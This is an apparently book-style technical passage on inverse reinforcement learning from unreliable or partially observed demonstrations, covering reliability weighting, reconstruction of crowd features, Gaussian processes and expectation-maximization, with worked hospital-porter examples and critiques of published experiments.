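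They write α = exp(−γ²), so that γ = 0 means full reliability, and give γ a Laplace prior, whose density falls off as exp(−c|γ|) for some constant c. Its sharp peak at 0 and long tails suit what they call sparse noise, where most actions are close to optimal and a few are far from it. A Gaussian prior would be easier to compute with but penalises outliers much more. For example, lowering α from 0.37 to 0.01 means raising γ from 1 to about 2.1. This roughly doubles the Laplace penalty, which is proportional to |γ|, but multiplies the Gaussian penalty, which is proportional to γ², by 4.6. An outlier therefore keeps more of its influence on the reward under the Gaussian prior.

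To fit the model, Zheng and colleagues use expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the parameters. In the first step they hold the reward fixed and estimate the reliability of each action. No exact formula exists for this, so they rewrite the Laplace distribution as a mixture of Gaussians of many widths and add a second latent variable λ, the inverse variance of the Gaussian that applies to a given action. They then treat γ and λ as independent, an approximation that lets them update each in turn:

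E[λ] = β / √E[γ²],  q(γ) ∝ P(a|s, γ; R) · N(γ; 0, 1/E[λ])

Here β controls the sharpness of the prior, q(γ) is the current estimate of γ's distribution, and N is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/E[λ]. An action that fits the current reward badly raises E[γ²], which lowers λ and widens the Gaussian, so γ can grow further. A clear outlier can therefore lose most of its weight while ordinary actions keep theirs. The averages over γ come from random sampling, which needed fewer than 80 samples on average, and the updates usually settled within ten rounds.

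The second step holds the reliabilities fixed and updates the reward. A random walk through possible reward functions spends more time on the more probable ones, and the new estimate is the average of those it visits. The two steps repeat until the reward stops changing.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid worlds with a random negative reward in each cell. For 90% of the recorded paths they drew α from a distribution centred on 0.9, and for the other 10% from one centred on 0.1. Their method had lower reward error than ordinary Bayesian IRL, matched the optimal policy better and separated good paths from bad ones more accurately. It also did better than a version with a Gaussian prior.

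However, these tests use one α for each whole path. This is much easier than estimating one for each action, because every step on a bad path adds evidence that the path is bad. A single step gives only weak evidence, so the prior matters more when estimating α for each action. The prior in these experiments was less sparse than its description suggests, because with β² = 1.5, well under half of its probability falls on values of α above 0.9. The simulated demonstrators also made exactly the kind of errors that the method assumes.

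Zheng and colleagues then used taxi records from Shenzhen, with about 500 road segments and more than 3,000 trips. They wanted to learn the preferences of drivers carrying passengers, and made 10% of the training trips anomalous by including empty taxis and trips that people had labelled as detours. On withheld trips with passengers, their method's negative log-likelihoods clustered around 0.04, meaning it gave each of the driver's choices an average probability of about 96%. Both rival methods did clearly worse. On data from four different days, their method was also best at identifying the empty taxis. Performance was not very sensitive to β, but declined when they made the prior too sharp to allow for outliers.

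Empty taxis have a different goal from full ones, so discarding their evidence was right. The porter's 12 short trips are less clear. If he made them on days when he was covering for someone else, the robot should discount them. But if he is somewhat inconsistent and takes the short way 12% of the time, they are the evidence that his dislike of crowds is moderate. If the method gives those 12 trips a reliability of 0.1 and the other 88 a reliability of 1, the inferred crowd weight moves from −2 to about −3.4. Under that weight the short trips look even more anomalous, so the method lowers their reliability again. Only the priors on reliability and reward limit this feedback.

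The same arithmetic applies if the 12 short trips are tracking errors. The method would discount them too, but it can't distinguish the porter's errors from the tracker's.

### Confidence weights in 2026

Per-action reliability has not become standard in IRL. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods require the designer to specify one rationality coefficient, which plays the role of α. The paper leaves estimating it from demonstrations to future work. There has been more work in imitation learning, which aims for a good policy and where the demonstrator's true reward matters less. For example, *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) weights each subtask within a demonstration by how correctly the person performed it.

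*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of this view. Zheng and colleagues could find outliers without labels because they assumed that most behaviour was good. Pan and colleagues drop that assumption and rely on differences between demonstrators. They assume that a fraction α_i of demonstrator i's recorded state-action pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from a suboptimal policy that all the demonstrators share. The method estimates each α_i and the probability that each pair is optimal.

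Skilled demonstrators produce more of the good moves, so knowing who probably made a move helps in judging whether it was good. Suppose the robot has equally long records of two porters, who make good moves 90% and 10% of the time. A good move then has a 90% chance of having come from the first porter, and a bad move only a 10% chance. Pan and colleagues train a classifier to predict who made each move, convert its predictions into the probability that the move was good, use those probabilities to update the α_i, and repeat. Identity is less informative when skills are similar. If the two porters make good moves 15% and 5% of the time, a good move has a 75% chance of having come from the first porter, but a bad move has a 47% chance.

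The model fits the data equally well if good and bad swap places and each α_i becomes 1 − α_i, so the method may learn the labels in reverse. An expert has to check a few moves to determine which label is which. Pan and colleagues used five checks in their main experiments, and one worked about as well.

They tested the method on simulated robots with six demonstrators. When skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimated levels were off by less than 0.004 on average. When it ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the errors grew to between 0.03 and 0.13, and the method labelled too many moves optimal. On a four-legged robot, only 52% of the moves it first labelled optimal were optimal. A second stage, which updates the labels while the new policy trains, raised this to 98%. The final policy earned an average of 5,932, compared with 1,473 for the best competing method trained on the same mixed data.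 A standard imitation method trained only on the truly optimal moves earned 5,542, but it did better than the new method on the other three low-skill tasks.

These are large gains, but the second stage keeps a fixed top fraction of the moves as good examples, and Pan and colleagues set that fraction to the true share of optimal moves, which a user would rarely know. When they set the fraction to 20% on the four-legged robot's low-skill data, where the true share was 10%, the return fell from 5,932 to 1,757. They also built the data by mixing moves from two policies, as their model assumes, whereas real demonstrators have more varied faults.

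Another way to get reliable observations is to ask the demonstrator to attend to particular features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature i its own rationality weight β_i, which reflects how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. In this model β_i always multiplies the reward weight θ_i, so the robot can't tell from one batch of demonstrations whether he overlooked a feature or doesn't care about it. The robot therefore requests a second batch in which he attends to specified features, and the model assigns those features a high β_i. For example, if the porter never seems to mind noise outside the wards, the robot could ask him to demonstrate again with noise in mind.

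In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a second language model as a judge to set the weights. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a language model's answers and the comparisons train a reward model. The judge estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each comparison, and the comparison's weight falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as that estimate rises. Horter and colleagues report that this made the trained model less likely to prefer biased answers, even though their default training data contained three biased comparisons for every sound one. Because the weights stay between 0 and 1, they can reduce a biased comparison's influence but can't reverse its direction. Discounting every comparison equally would have left the biased majority with the most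 influence, so the method depends on the judge's ability to distinguish biased comparisons from sound ones. For some biases, the judge tended to give higher estimates to sound comparisons than to biased ones, and Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect and correct these reversals.

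## Third view: reconstruct the features the demonstrator could see

The third view is for features such as crowds, which change during a trip and can be seen only from nearby. The learner estimates what the porter knew about these features at each moment and judges each step by that knowledge.

Suppose the two corridors on the short way that get crowded are both packed on half of all mornings and both empty on the other half. The porter has to choose at the first junction, where he can see neither corridor, and he doesn't turn back. On average he expects one crowded corridor, so the short way is worth −6 to him, the same as the long way. He therefore takes each route half the time, whether or not the corridors are packed.

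Now suppose the hospital's cameras tell the robot exactly how crowded every corridor was. On crowded mornings, the porter takes the short way half the time. If the robot fixes the corridor weight at −1, it infers a crowd weight of −1, half the true value. (Empty mornings don't affect this estimate, because neither route has a crowd.) If it fits the corridor weight as well, both weights come out at zero, as though he chose at random. The camera data makes the inference worse because it includes crowding the porter couldn't see. A robot that uses the crowd he expected gets the correct crowd weight of −2.

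### Judging each step by what the walker knew

Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010) built this idea into maximum-entropy IRL in *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*. They wanted robots to move through shopping malls and airports as people do, for example by walking with the flow. They assume that a walker estimates the crowd's density and movement from what is nearby, plans a path to his goal, and replans as his estimates change. The record contains only the path he took, not the plans he dropped.

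This matters most when he changes his mind. Say the porter walks one corridor of the short way, sees a packed corridor ahead, and goes back to take the long way. He has walked eight quiet corridors, for a total of −8. Going the long way from the start would have totalled −6, so under ordinary maximum-entropy IRL his trip is only about a seventh as probable, even though each decision was reasonable when he made it.

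Henry and colleagues therefore work through each recorded path one time step at a time. At time t, the observer updates the crowd features in a small window around the walker, which stands in for what he can see, and uses prior estimates elsewhere.

Next it works out what the walker would be likely to do, given those features. Henry and colleagues use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so write c for the cost weights and f_t(i, j) for the estimated features of moving from place i to place j. The usual backward pass gives Z′, the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths from each place to the goal. The forward pass gives Z, the same sum over paths from the walker to each place. The expected number of times he moves from i to j is then

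D_t(i, j) = Z(i) · exp(−c·f_t(i, j)) · Z′(j) / Z′(start).

In the original hospital example, the short way contributes e⁻⁸ and the long way e⁻⁶. The expected use of a corridor on the short way is e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁶), or 0.12, which matches the porter's 12 short trips in 100.

The observer then compares recorded and expected features over the next H steps only:

∇_t = f̃_t − Σ D_t(i, j) f_t(i, j)

Here f̃_t adds up the features of the recorded moves between t and t + H, and the sum runs over the moves the demonstrator could make in that time. The observer then updates the weights by c ← c · exp(−η∇_t), where η is the step size. It moves to t + 1, updates the window and repeats the procedure.

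The comparison stops after H steps because by then he will have replanned, using information he doesn't have at time t. But his plan at time t still runs to the goal, so the observer has to make both passes over the whole map at every step. A path of 60 steps needs 60 pairs of passes, while the original method needs one. *Forecasting Interactive Dynamics of Pedestrians with Fictitious Play* (2016) uses a similar scheme for prediction, recomputing each pedestrian's policy every time the features around him change.

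Henry and colleagues sort density into four bins, each with its own weight, so the cost doesn't have to rise in proportion to the number of people. Another 12 bins describe how nearby people are moving relative to the walker (four ranges of direction, three of speed), and one feature measures distance. The fitted weights look sensible, with a low cost for moving with the flow and a much higher cost for moving in any other direction relative to it.

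### Estimating the crowd from a few readings

The prior estimates and the corrections to them come from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It predicts values at unmeasured points from nearby measurements and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Henry and colleagues use one for density and two for the direction of flow, one for each axis of the map. They first use simulated pedestrian traffic to build a mean model, which gives the usual crowd at each place.

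When new readings arrive, the observer subtracts the mean model's prediction from each one. It fits a new Gaussian process to these deviations, predicts the deviation everywhere on the map, and adds the result to the mean model.

Suppose the usual density at a junction is 2 and the robot now measures 5, a deviation of 3. Let the Gaussian process have a kernel length of 2 m, which sets how far a reading's influence spreads. Let the signal variance, which describes how much the crowd tends to depart from its average, be 1, and let the noise variance of the sensor be 0.25. With a single reading, the predicted deviation at a distance of d metres is

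3 × exp(−d² / (2 × 2²)) / (1 + 0.25).

At the junction this is 2.4, so the updated density is 4.4, slightly below the reading because the reading may be inaccurate. The estimate is about 3.5 two metres away and about 2.03 six metres away, where it is almost back to the usual value.

Henry and colleagues use the old readings only to estimate what is usual, for which they are good evidence. Adding the new reading to the old data and refitting the mean model would be simpler, but it would treat a reading from last month as equally good evidence about the crowd now. If the robot already had 19 readings at this junction averaging 2, a new reading of 5 would raise the estimate only to about 2.15.

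A Gaussian process also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, but the planner uses only the best estimate. The ignored uncertainty matters when density is divided into bins. Suppose "heavy" begins at a density of 3. The estimate two metres from the junction is 3.5, which puts that spot in the heavy bin, although under this model there is nearly a 30% chance that the true density is below 3. Averaging the cost over the possible densities would account for this chance.

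### Tests in a crowd simulator

Henry and colleagues took their demonstrations from a simulator that computer-graphics researchers had built to animate crowds. After learning the weights from ordinary pedestrian traffic, they put the robot into the simulator as one more person, so the crowd reacted to it. The robot planned the path that scored best under the learned weights, and replanned whenever it had new readings.

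The numerical test used a scene that was not in the training data. Three streams of people filled a walkway, the outer two going the robot's way and the middle one coming towards it. For several start and goal points, Henry and colleagues compared the robot's path with the path that the simulator gave a person, measuring the distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other. Over six runs, the learned planner had a mean distance of 0.9 and a maximum of 2.3, compared with 1.4 and 3.3 for the shortest path.

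In one run, the robot detected people coming towards it and planned to join an outer stream, but only as far as its sensors reached. Beyond that point, its plan returned to the middle of the walkway because the robot had not yet detected the oncoming people there. It detected them as it moved forward, and stayed in the outer stream.

The learned weights clearly produced more natural paths than a planner that ignores people, but that is a weak baseline. Henry and colleagues did not run ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on the same data, or their own method without the Gaussian processes, so we can't tell from the test how much either the window or the reconstruction helped. The demonstrations also came from a simulator whose planner, as they mention when discussing earlier work, assumes global knowledge of where everyone is and which way they are moving. The simulated demonstrators therefore knew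 far more than the window allowed for, so the training data violated the method's main assumption.

### When the walker knows more or less than the model assumes

A robot can badly misjudge a demonstrator's preferences if it is wrong about what he knows. On the mornings described earlier, when the short way is packed half the time, a visitor might have the porter's preferences but expect no crowds. He would value the short way at −4 and the long way at −6, so he would take the short way on 88 trips in 100. If the robot assumes that he expects one crowded corridor, as the hospital's averages suggest, it infers a crowd weight of exactly 0.

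The robot can also make the opposite error and assume the porter knows less than he does. Suppose the short way is packed on only one morning in five, and a colleague always tells the porter which kind of morning it is. He takes the long way on 88% of packed mornings and 12% of empty ones, or about 27% overall. A robot that assumes he is relying on the average will infer a crowd weight of about −2.5 instead of −2. Here the cameras would be useful, because they would show that his choices vary with crowds the robot assumed he couldn't see.

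The correction also ignores what the porter remembers. It uses only current readings, so it assigns a corridor outside the window its usual density even if he walked through it a minute ago and found it packed. The more demanding approach of modelling his full beliefs would include such memories.

The robot also has to choose H. Setting H = 1 amounts to assuming that he reacts to every new piece of information. If he walks into a group of people while looking at his phone, the robot counts this as evidence that he doesn't mind them. A longer H allows for inattention, but the robot doesn't know at which steps he replans. If he replans every five steps and H = 5, four out of five comparisons extend past a point where he replanned, and the robot judges the moves after that point by out-of-date features. Henry and colleagues don't report comparing different values of H.

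This view also assumes that the observer can measure whatever is in the demonstrator's window, which is automatically true in a simulator. A robot ten metres behind the porter has a different window from his. Henry and colleagues suggest that several robots could pool their readings to build a better map of the crowd. This would help the robots plan their own routes, but when inferring the porter's reward, they should leave out readings of places he couldn't see.

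### Real pedestrians

In *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Pineau later tested learned crowd costs on a robotic wheelchair among real people. Its depth camera covers 57 degrees in front of the chair and reaches about 5 m. An expert drove the chair by joystick, mostly in a busy laboratory, for 17 recordings of one to three minutes each. Kim and Pineau used a form of Bayesian IRL to fit weights for density, speed, direction of movement and distance to the goal.

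The pedestrians' direction mattered more than their density, and their speed hardly mattered. In an example with two cells equally far from the goal, a crowded cell whose occupants are leaving has a cost of −1.0, while an empty cell that someone is about to enter has a cost of 0.8. The chair therefore favours steering towards cells that pedestrians are leaving.

Kim and Pineau staged three kinds of encounter and ran each one ten times with the learned planner, a human driver and a standard planner that treats people as obstacles. When a pedestrian crossed from the side, the closest approach averaged 1.50 m for the learned planner, 1.49 m for the human and 0.75 m for the standard planner. In a head-on meeting, the averages were 1.62, 1.64 and 1.16 m respectively.

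They also ran the chair in a busy university hallway where it had not been trained, with a person on board who could take over. That person issued 18% of the velocity commands with the learned planner and 68% with the standard one. The learned planner was cautious, taking 49 seconds on average compared with 41 for the human driver. Most interventions happened because the camera couldn't see people outside its narrow view.

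These results are good evidence that an observer can learn useful crowd costs from local features and apply them in a new place. They don't test the reconstruction step, because Kim and Pineau don't estimate anything about the crowd outside the camera's view. A map of usual densities would not have prevented most of those interventions. A robot can use such a map to predict that a corridor is probably busy, which helps in choosing a route, but not to locate a person right next to it.

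The wheelchair recordings also have the problem of mismatched views, because the driver could turn his head to see things outside the camera's view. If he swerved to avoid someone approaching from the side, the recording might contain the swerve but not the person, and the fit would have to account for the swerve using something else in view.

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025) treat several pedestrians as demonstrators together, each responding to the others as part of its surroundings.

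### Gaussian processes over rewards

Several methods use a Gaussian process to model the reward instead of the surroundings. In the crowd method, the Gaussian process maps a location to a crowd density. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011), it maps a set of feature values, such as a crowd density, to a reward. The reward therefore doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the features. For example, the porter may not mind a few people but hate a packed corridor.

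The observer never sees any rewards, so Levine and colleagues search for reward values that make the demonstrations likely under the maximum-entropy model while keeping the reward function simple. The search also estimates how much each feature matters. One of their tests used a grid of coloured objects, where being near the first colour was good if the second was also close and bad if it wasn't. With 16 or more demonstrations, the learned reward led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. Maximum-entropy IRL with a weighted sum of features did consistently worse. The search can get stuck in a local optimum, so they had to restart it from random points.

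This doesn't help with missing features, because the method needs the feature values of every state it considers. If the robot doesn't know how crowded the short way was, it has no crowd value to put into the reward function, however flexible that function is. The two kinds of Gaussian process could work together, with one estimating the crowd and the other estimating how the crowd affects the porter's reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) adds more layers between the features and the reward and allows for noise in those layers, but it also starts from a complete table of features.

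Qiao and Beling (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, apply the idea to incomplete records. For each state where the observer saw the demonstrator act, they draw a graph with an arrow from the chosen action to each rejected one. An arrow is more probable under a candidate reward that makes the chosen action worth much more than the rejected one, and a noise term allows for occasional contradictions. The Gaussian process then predicts rewards in unobserved states from the rewards in similar observed states.

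They tested this on a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley and must rock back and forth to build up speed. The observer saw behaviour in only half of the states, yet the inferred reward led to a policy that escaped about as quickly as one based on the true reward. This result is encouraging for cases of occlusion where the hidden places resemble visible ones. If the robot has seen the porter avoid one door with a keypad, it can guess that he dislikes another keypad door that is out of sight. But it can't infer how crowded the corridor behind that door was this morning.

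### Avoiding the need for distant features

An observer can sometimes manage without features of the routes not taken. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, compare the demonstrated path only with small variations on it. Let u be the sequence of d action values along the path, g the gradient of the total reward with respect to u, and H the matrix of second derivatives (unrelated to the H steps above). They approximate the maximum-entropy probability of the path by a Gaussian around it:

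log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

The first term is largest when the gradient is zero and no small change would improve the path. The second is larger when the reward falls steeply on either side of the path. The fitted reward therefore places the path near the top of a sharp peak.

For the hospital robot, this means learning from how much room the porter gives a group of people as he passes them, a distance it can measure from nearby. Levine and Koltun instead wanted to handle tasks with too many dimensions for ordinary planning, and to learn from people who do each part of a task well but choose a poor overall route. In a navigation test with such demonstrators, their method recovered the correct behaviour, but ordinary maximum-entropy IRL did not, however many examples it had.

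The drawback is that the method can't use his choice between the long way and the short way as evidence, although that choice may be the clearest sign of how he feels about crowds. It also can't use density bins, because it needs features that change smoothly with position.

### Smoothing across similar places

All of these methods can still go wrong if a few feature estimates are bad. Boularias, Krömer and Peters (2012), in *Structured Apprenticeship Learning*, deal with this by assuming that similar places usually call for the same action. They join similar states in a graph, for instance each cell to its neighbours, and give a policy a bonus λ for every joined pair in which it picks the same action:

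P(π) ∝ exp( expected reward of π + λ × number of joined pairs with the same action )

The method learns λ from the demonstrations, along with the reward weights. If the demonstrator often changes direction between neighbouring cells, the learned λ is low and the smoothing is weak.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to cross a grid to a goal with a reward of 1 and avoid hazards with a reward of −20. Boularias and colleagues learned the weights from a clean demonstration, then gave randomly chosen cells in new grids a false hazard value of up to 0.2. Because the hazard weight was −20, these cells could appear to have a reward as low as −4, and the robot using ordinary maximum-entropy IRL spent most of its time avoiding harmless cells. The smoothed policy did much better when many cells were noisy. It did slightly worse with little or no noise, because it sometimes went straight where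 it should have turned.

Since the demonstration was clean, this test concerns acting on bad features after the observer has learned the reward. It doesn't show that smoothing would protect the inference of the reward. A second test was closer to real sensing. A simulated robot hand had to use incomplete three-dimensional scans to grasp unfamiliar objects by their handles. After six demonstrations on one object, the smoothed method picked out handles better than the alternatives.

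In the hospital, smoothing would stop the robot from detouring around a corridor that a faulty sensor shows as packed when all the neighbouring corridors are clear. It would also make the robot slower to avoid a corridor that really is packed. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because the full calculation covers every possible policy. On a grid of only 250 cells, Boularias and colleagues considered only policies that differed from the demonstration in at most one state, and learning still took 173 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for maximum-entropy IRL.

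## Fourth view: average over the hidden actions and states

An observer that knows a step is missing can treat the missing part as a latent variable. It considers every way the demonstrator might have completed the step, gives each one a probability, and learns from the average. This view suits occlusion and hidden parts of actions.

Suppose the porter loads boxes onto his trolley and grips each one either gently or firmly. The robot can't see his grip, but it can see whether he handles the box slowly or fast. Earlier measurements show that he is slow with 80% of the boxes he grips gently and 30% of those he grips firmly. Today he handles 7 boxes out of 10 slowly, and the robot must estimate how much he values gentleness. Leaving out the grip would give the grip feature a gradient of zero, as happened with the keypad. Treating every slow box as gently gripped would ignore the fact that he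 also handles some firmly gripped boxes slowly.

### Filling in the recorded counts

Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, built averaging into maximum-entropy IRL. They split a complete path X into the part Y that the observer saw and the part Z that it didn't. Z can be several whole steps or one component of an action, such as force. Bogert and colleagues replace the recorded feature counts with an expectation:

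f̂ = Σ_Y P̃(Y) Σ_Z Pr(Z|Y) f(Y ∪ Z)

Here P̃(Y) is the fraction of the records that show Y, and f(Y ∪ Z) is the feature count of the path formed by filling the gap in Y with Z. If nothing is hidden, this average is the ordinary recorded count.

Sometimes the visible part leaves only one possibility. In the fire-door example, if the robot sees the porter in the three visible corridors of the short way, he must have walked the hidden one too. That completion has a probability of 1, so the average crowd count returns to 0.24 and the robot recovers the crowd weight of −2. With the boxes, both grips remain possible whatever the robot sees, and it needs Pr(Z|Y) to weigh them:

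Pr(Z|Y) = Pr(Y, Z) / Σ_Z′ Pr(Y, Z′)

These probabilities come from the model the robot is trying to fit, so the unknown model now appears on both sides of the matching condition.

The division makes the problem non-convex. In ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, any mixture of two distributions that match the recorded counts also matches them. The following example shows how this can fail here, using a record with 7 slow boxes in 10 and ignoring the known timing. In the first distribution, 70% of boxes are gentle and slow and 30% are firm and fast. The expected gentle share is 0.70, and filling in the record also gives 0.70. In the second, 30% of boxes are slow, and half of the boxes are gentle at either speed, so both figures are 0.50. An equal mixture of the two has an expected gentle share of 0.60, but 85% of its slow boxes and 35% of its fast ones are gentle. Filling in the record therefore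 gives 0.70, so the mixture fails the condition that both distributions met.

### The log-linear approximation

Bogert and colleagues took this formulation from Wang, Schuurmans and Zhao (2012), in *The Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*, who developed it for statistical models in general. One of their examples is a record of people's heights that omits their sex. Maximising entropy as before, with multipliers θ and η for the constraints, gives

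−log Pr(X) − 1 + θ·f_X + η + [P̃(Y)/Pr(Y)] θ·(E[f|Y] − f_X) = 0,

where f_X is the feature count of path X and E[f|Y] is the average count over all the paths that share its visible part. The last term is new. It contains the unknown probabilities, so the equation has no simple solution for Pr(X). Wang and colleagues drop that term, which leaves the familiar form

Pr(X) ≈ exp(θ·f_X) / Ξ(θ),

where Ξ(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_X) over all complete paths.

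The dropped term isn't always small. If Y's probability under the model equals its recorded frequency, then P̃(Y)/Pr(Y) is 1 and the two θ·f_X terms cancel. Keeping the term would then make every completion of Y equally likely, whatever its reward. The log-linear form therefore simplifies the calculation but also adds the assumption that the demonstrator favours high-reward actions when he is out of sight as well as in view.

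Under this assumption, the observer can look for the weights that make the visible record most probable. The gradient of the average log-probability is the filled-in counts minus the expected counts:

∇L(θ) = f̂(θ) − Σ_X Pr(X; θ) f_X

The matching condition holds wherever the gradient is zero. Bogert and colleagues state this result as Theorem 1: if complete paths have a log-linear distribution, the reward that maximises the likelihood of the incomplete record also maximises entropy under the filled-in constraints.

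This is true in a limited sense. Once the search has converged, the filled-in counts are fixed numbers, and no distribution that matches them has higher entropy. But other weights may produce different filled-in counts, and the distribution that matches those may have higher entropy. Wang and colleagues show that the candidate with the highest likelihood and the candidate with the highest entropy are generally different. Bogert and colleagues also say that their solution may not be optimal.

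Meeting the matching condition doesn't guarantee a good fit either. Suppose the robot can tell only whether the porter used the same grip on two boxes in a row, and he did so for 68% of pairs. A gentle share of 0.8 predicts 68%, and so does a share of 0.2. A share of 0.5 also meets the condition and has the highest entropy of the three, but it predicts only 50%. It meets the condition because, under that model, two matching grips are as likely to be gentle as firm. Filling in the record therefore gives an average of one gentle grip per pair, which is also the model's expected number.

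### Expectation-maximization

EM avoids having to solve for both sides of the condition at once. The E-step uses the current weights θ⁽ᵗ⁾ to work out the probability of each completion and average the feature counts:

f̂⁽ᵗ⁾ = Σ_Y P̃(Y) Σ_Z Pr(Z|Y; θ⁽ᵗ⁾) f(Y ∪ Z)

The M-step runs ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on these averages, as if they were recorded counts, to get new weights. This problem is convex because the averages stay fixed during the step. The two steps alternate until the weights stop changing. Wang and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the visible record never falls from one round to the next.

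The first weights are random, and different starts can lead to different answers, so Bogert and colleagues run the whole procedure several times and keep the result with the highest entropy. The entropy is easy to calculate at the end of a run because it equals log Ξ(θ) − θ·f̂.

For the boxes, let θ be the reward for a gentle grip and give a firm grip a reward of 0. The model's share of gentle grips is then e^θ / (1 + e^θ). Suppose a run starts from a share of 0.50, which is a weight of 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a slow box was gentle is

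0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73,

and the same calculation gives 0.22 for a fast box. Averaged over 7 slow boxes and 3 fast ones, the expected share of gentle grips is 0.58. The M-step chooses the weight that produces this share, ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.31.

Starting the next round from 0.58 gives 0.63. The share keeps rising towards 0.80. At that point, a box handled slowly has a 91% chance of having been gripped gently, a box handled fast has a 53% chance, and the average is again 0.80. The weight is then ln 4, or 1.39. This answer fits the record, because a porter who grips 80% of boxes gently will handle 70% of them slowly (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3).

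The last part of the climb is slow. After ten rounds the share is still 0.78. If the robot stops as soon as a round changes the share by less than 0.01, it stops at 0.76.

If the robot starts from even odds and labels each box with its likelier grip, it labels all the slow boxes gentle and all the fast ones firm. This gives a share of 0.70 and a weight of 0.85, well below 1.39. A thousand more boxes in the same proportions wouldn't change this. A better model wouldn't fix the labels either. If the robot knew that the true share was 0.80, even a fast box would be slightly more likely to have been gentle than firm, so it would label every box gentle.

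Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022), in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, found the same pattern in randomly generated problems. They extended the averaging approach to noisy readings and compared it with ordinary maximum entropy applied to the likeliest labels. As observations accumulated, the labelling method's error levelled off, while the averaging method's error kept falling until it reached the level that unlimited observations would give. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel-choice models, similarly recommends averaging over the feasible routes when location records are incomplete, instead of treating one reconstructed route as the truth, which is what Ziebart and colleagues did with their taxi traces.

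### A fugitive under forest cover

The first of Bogert and colleagues' two experiments is the drone simulation in which IRL* did well despite the foliage. The grid has 12 sectors, and each of the fugitive's moves succeeds 90% of the time. The reward has three features: moving (which lowers the reward), reaching the safe sector, and reaching the penalty sector. The drone has the map and the odds of each move.

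Bogert and colleagues compared EM with IRL* and with maximum-entropy IRL after removing the hidden steps. Each method received up to 50 five-step paths from varied starting places, and the results are averages over 100 runs. EM used ten restarts.

When the whole grid was visible, EM had the same error as maximum-entropy IRL, as expected with no missing data to fill in. When both special sectors were hidden, the errors of EM and IRL* eventually reached zero, and EM's advantage over maximum-entropy IRL was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

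EM can learn about a sector that is never observed because the visible steps affect the probabilities of the hidden ones. If the fugitive heads for the trees beside the safe sector and doesn't reappear, many of the likely completions include that sector. The E-step adds those visits to the filled-in counts, which provides a gradient for updating the weight on the safe sector.

In the third condition, the forest cover was heavy and changed at random from path to path, which ruled out IRL*. The error of EM fell as the number of paths increased.

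This is good evidence that EM can handle a view that changes. However, it was not compared with another method in that condition, and when the cover was fixed, IRL* eventually did just as well. The problem was also very small, with only three weights to learn, and the correct dynamics were supplied.

### Balls that need a gentle grip

The second experiment resembles the box example, with people as the demonstrators. They sorted 24 balls, six of each of four types, into two bins by colour. Two types were soft clay, standing in for ripe fruit, and the other two were hard. A motion-capture system tracked each person's arm and a video camera recorded the scene, but nothing measured grip force. People took slightly longer on average when they handled a ball gently, but the times for the two kinds of handling overlapped a lot.

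Bogert and colleagues described the task as an MDP with 384 states. Each state combines the ball's position, its type, whether the person is holding it, and the duration of the previous action, which is divided into 12 bands. Duration corresponds to slow and fast in the box example. The person has seven actions, including gentle and firm versions of grabbing and releasing. The reward has 12 features, which cover putting each type of ball in the first bin, putting it in the second bin, and handling it gently.

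Every method learned from a single run in which one person sorted 24 balls. Bogert and colleagues then gave each inferred reward to a small robot arm with its own dynamics, and the arm planned how to sort 24 balls. A control method used ordinary maximum-entropy IRL with the true grips added to the record.

| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL, hidden steps removed | 23 | 1 | 11 |
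| IRL* | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Control with grips supplied | 23 | 1 | 0 |

Maximum-entropy IRL learned which bin each ball belonged in but nothing about grip, so the arm used its default firm grip and deformed most of the soft balls. With IRL*, the arm gripped one soft type and both hard types gently, and the other soft type firmly. EM converged after four iterations and chose the correct grip for all four types.

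The perfect score for damage makes the inference look more secure than it was. EM gave a weight of 0.37 to handling one soft type gently but only 0.011 to the other, while the control gave both about 0.5. In the robot's model, the arm succeeds 89% of the time with a firm grip and 83% with a gentle one. Putting the second soft type in its bin had a weight of 0.165. If the arm earns the reward for gentleness whether or not it drops the ball, a gentle grip is worthwhile only when its weight exceeds 0.06 × 0.165, or about 0.010. EM cleared that threshold by about 0.001. (One passage in Bogert's dissertation gives the success rates as 99% and 90%. With those figures the arm would have gripped this type firmly.)

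The baselines, IRL* and maximum-entropy IRL, also had less evidence than EM. They can't represent a step whose state is visible but whose action is partly hidden, so they had to treat the whole step as hidden. As a result, only EM used the timing, which was the main evidence about grip.

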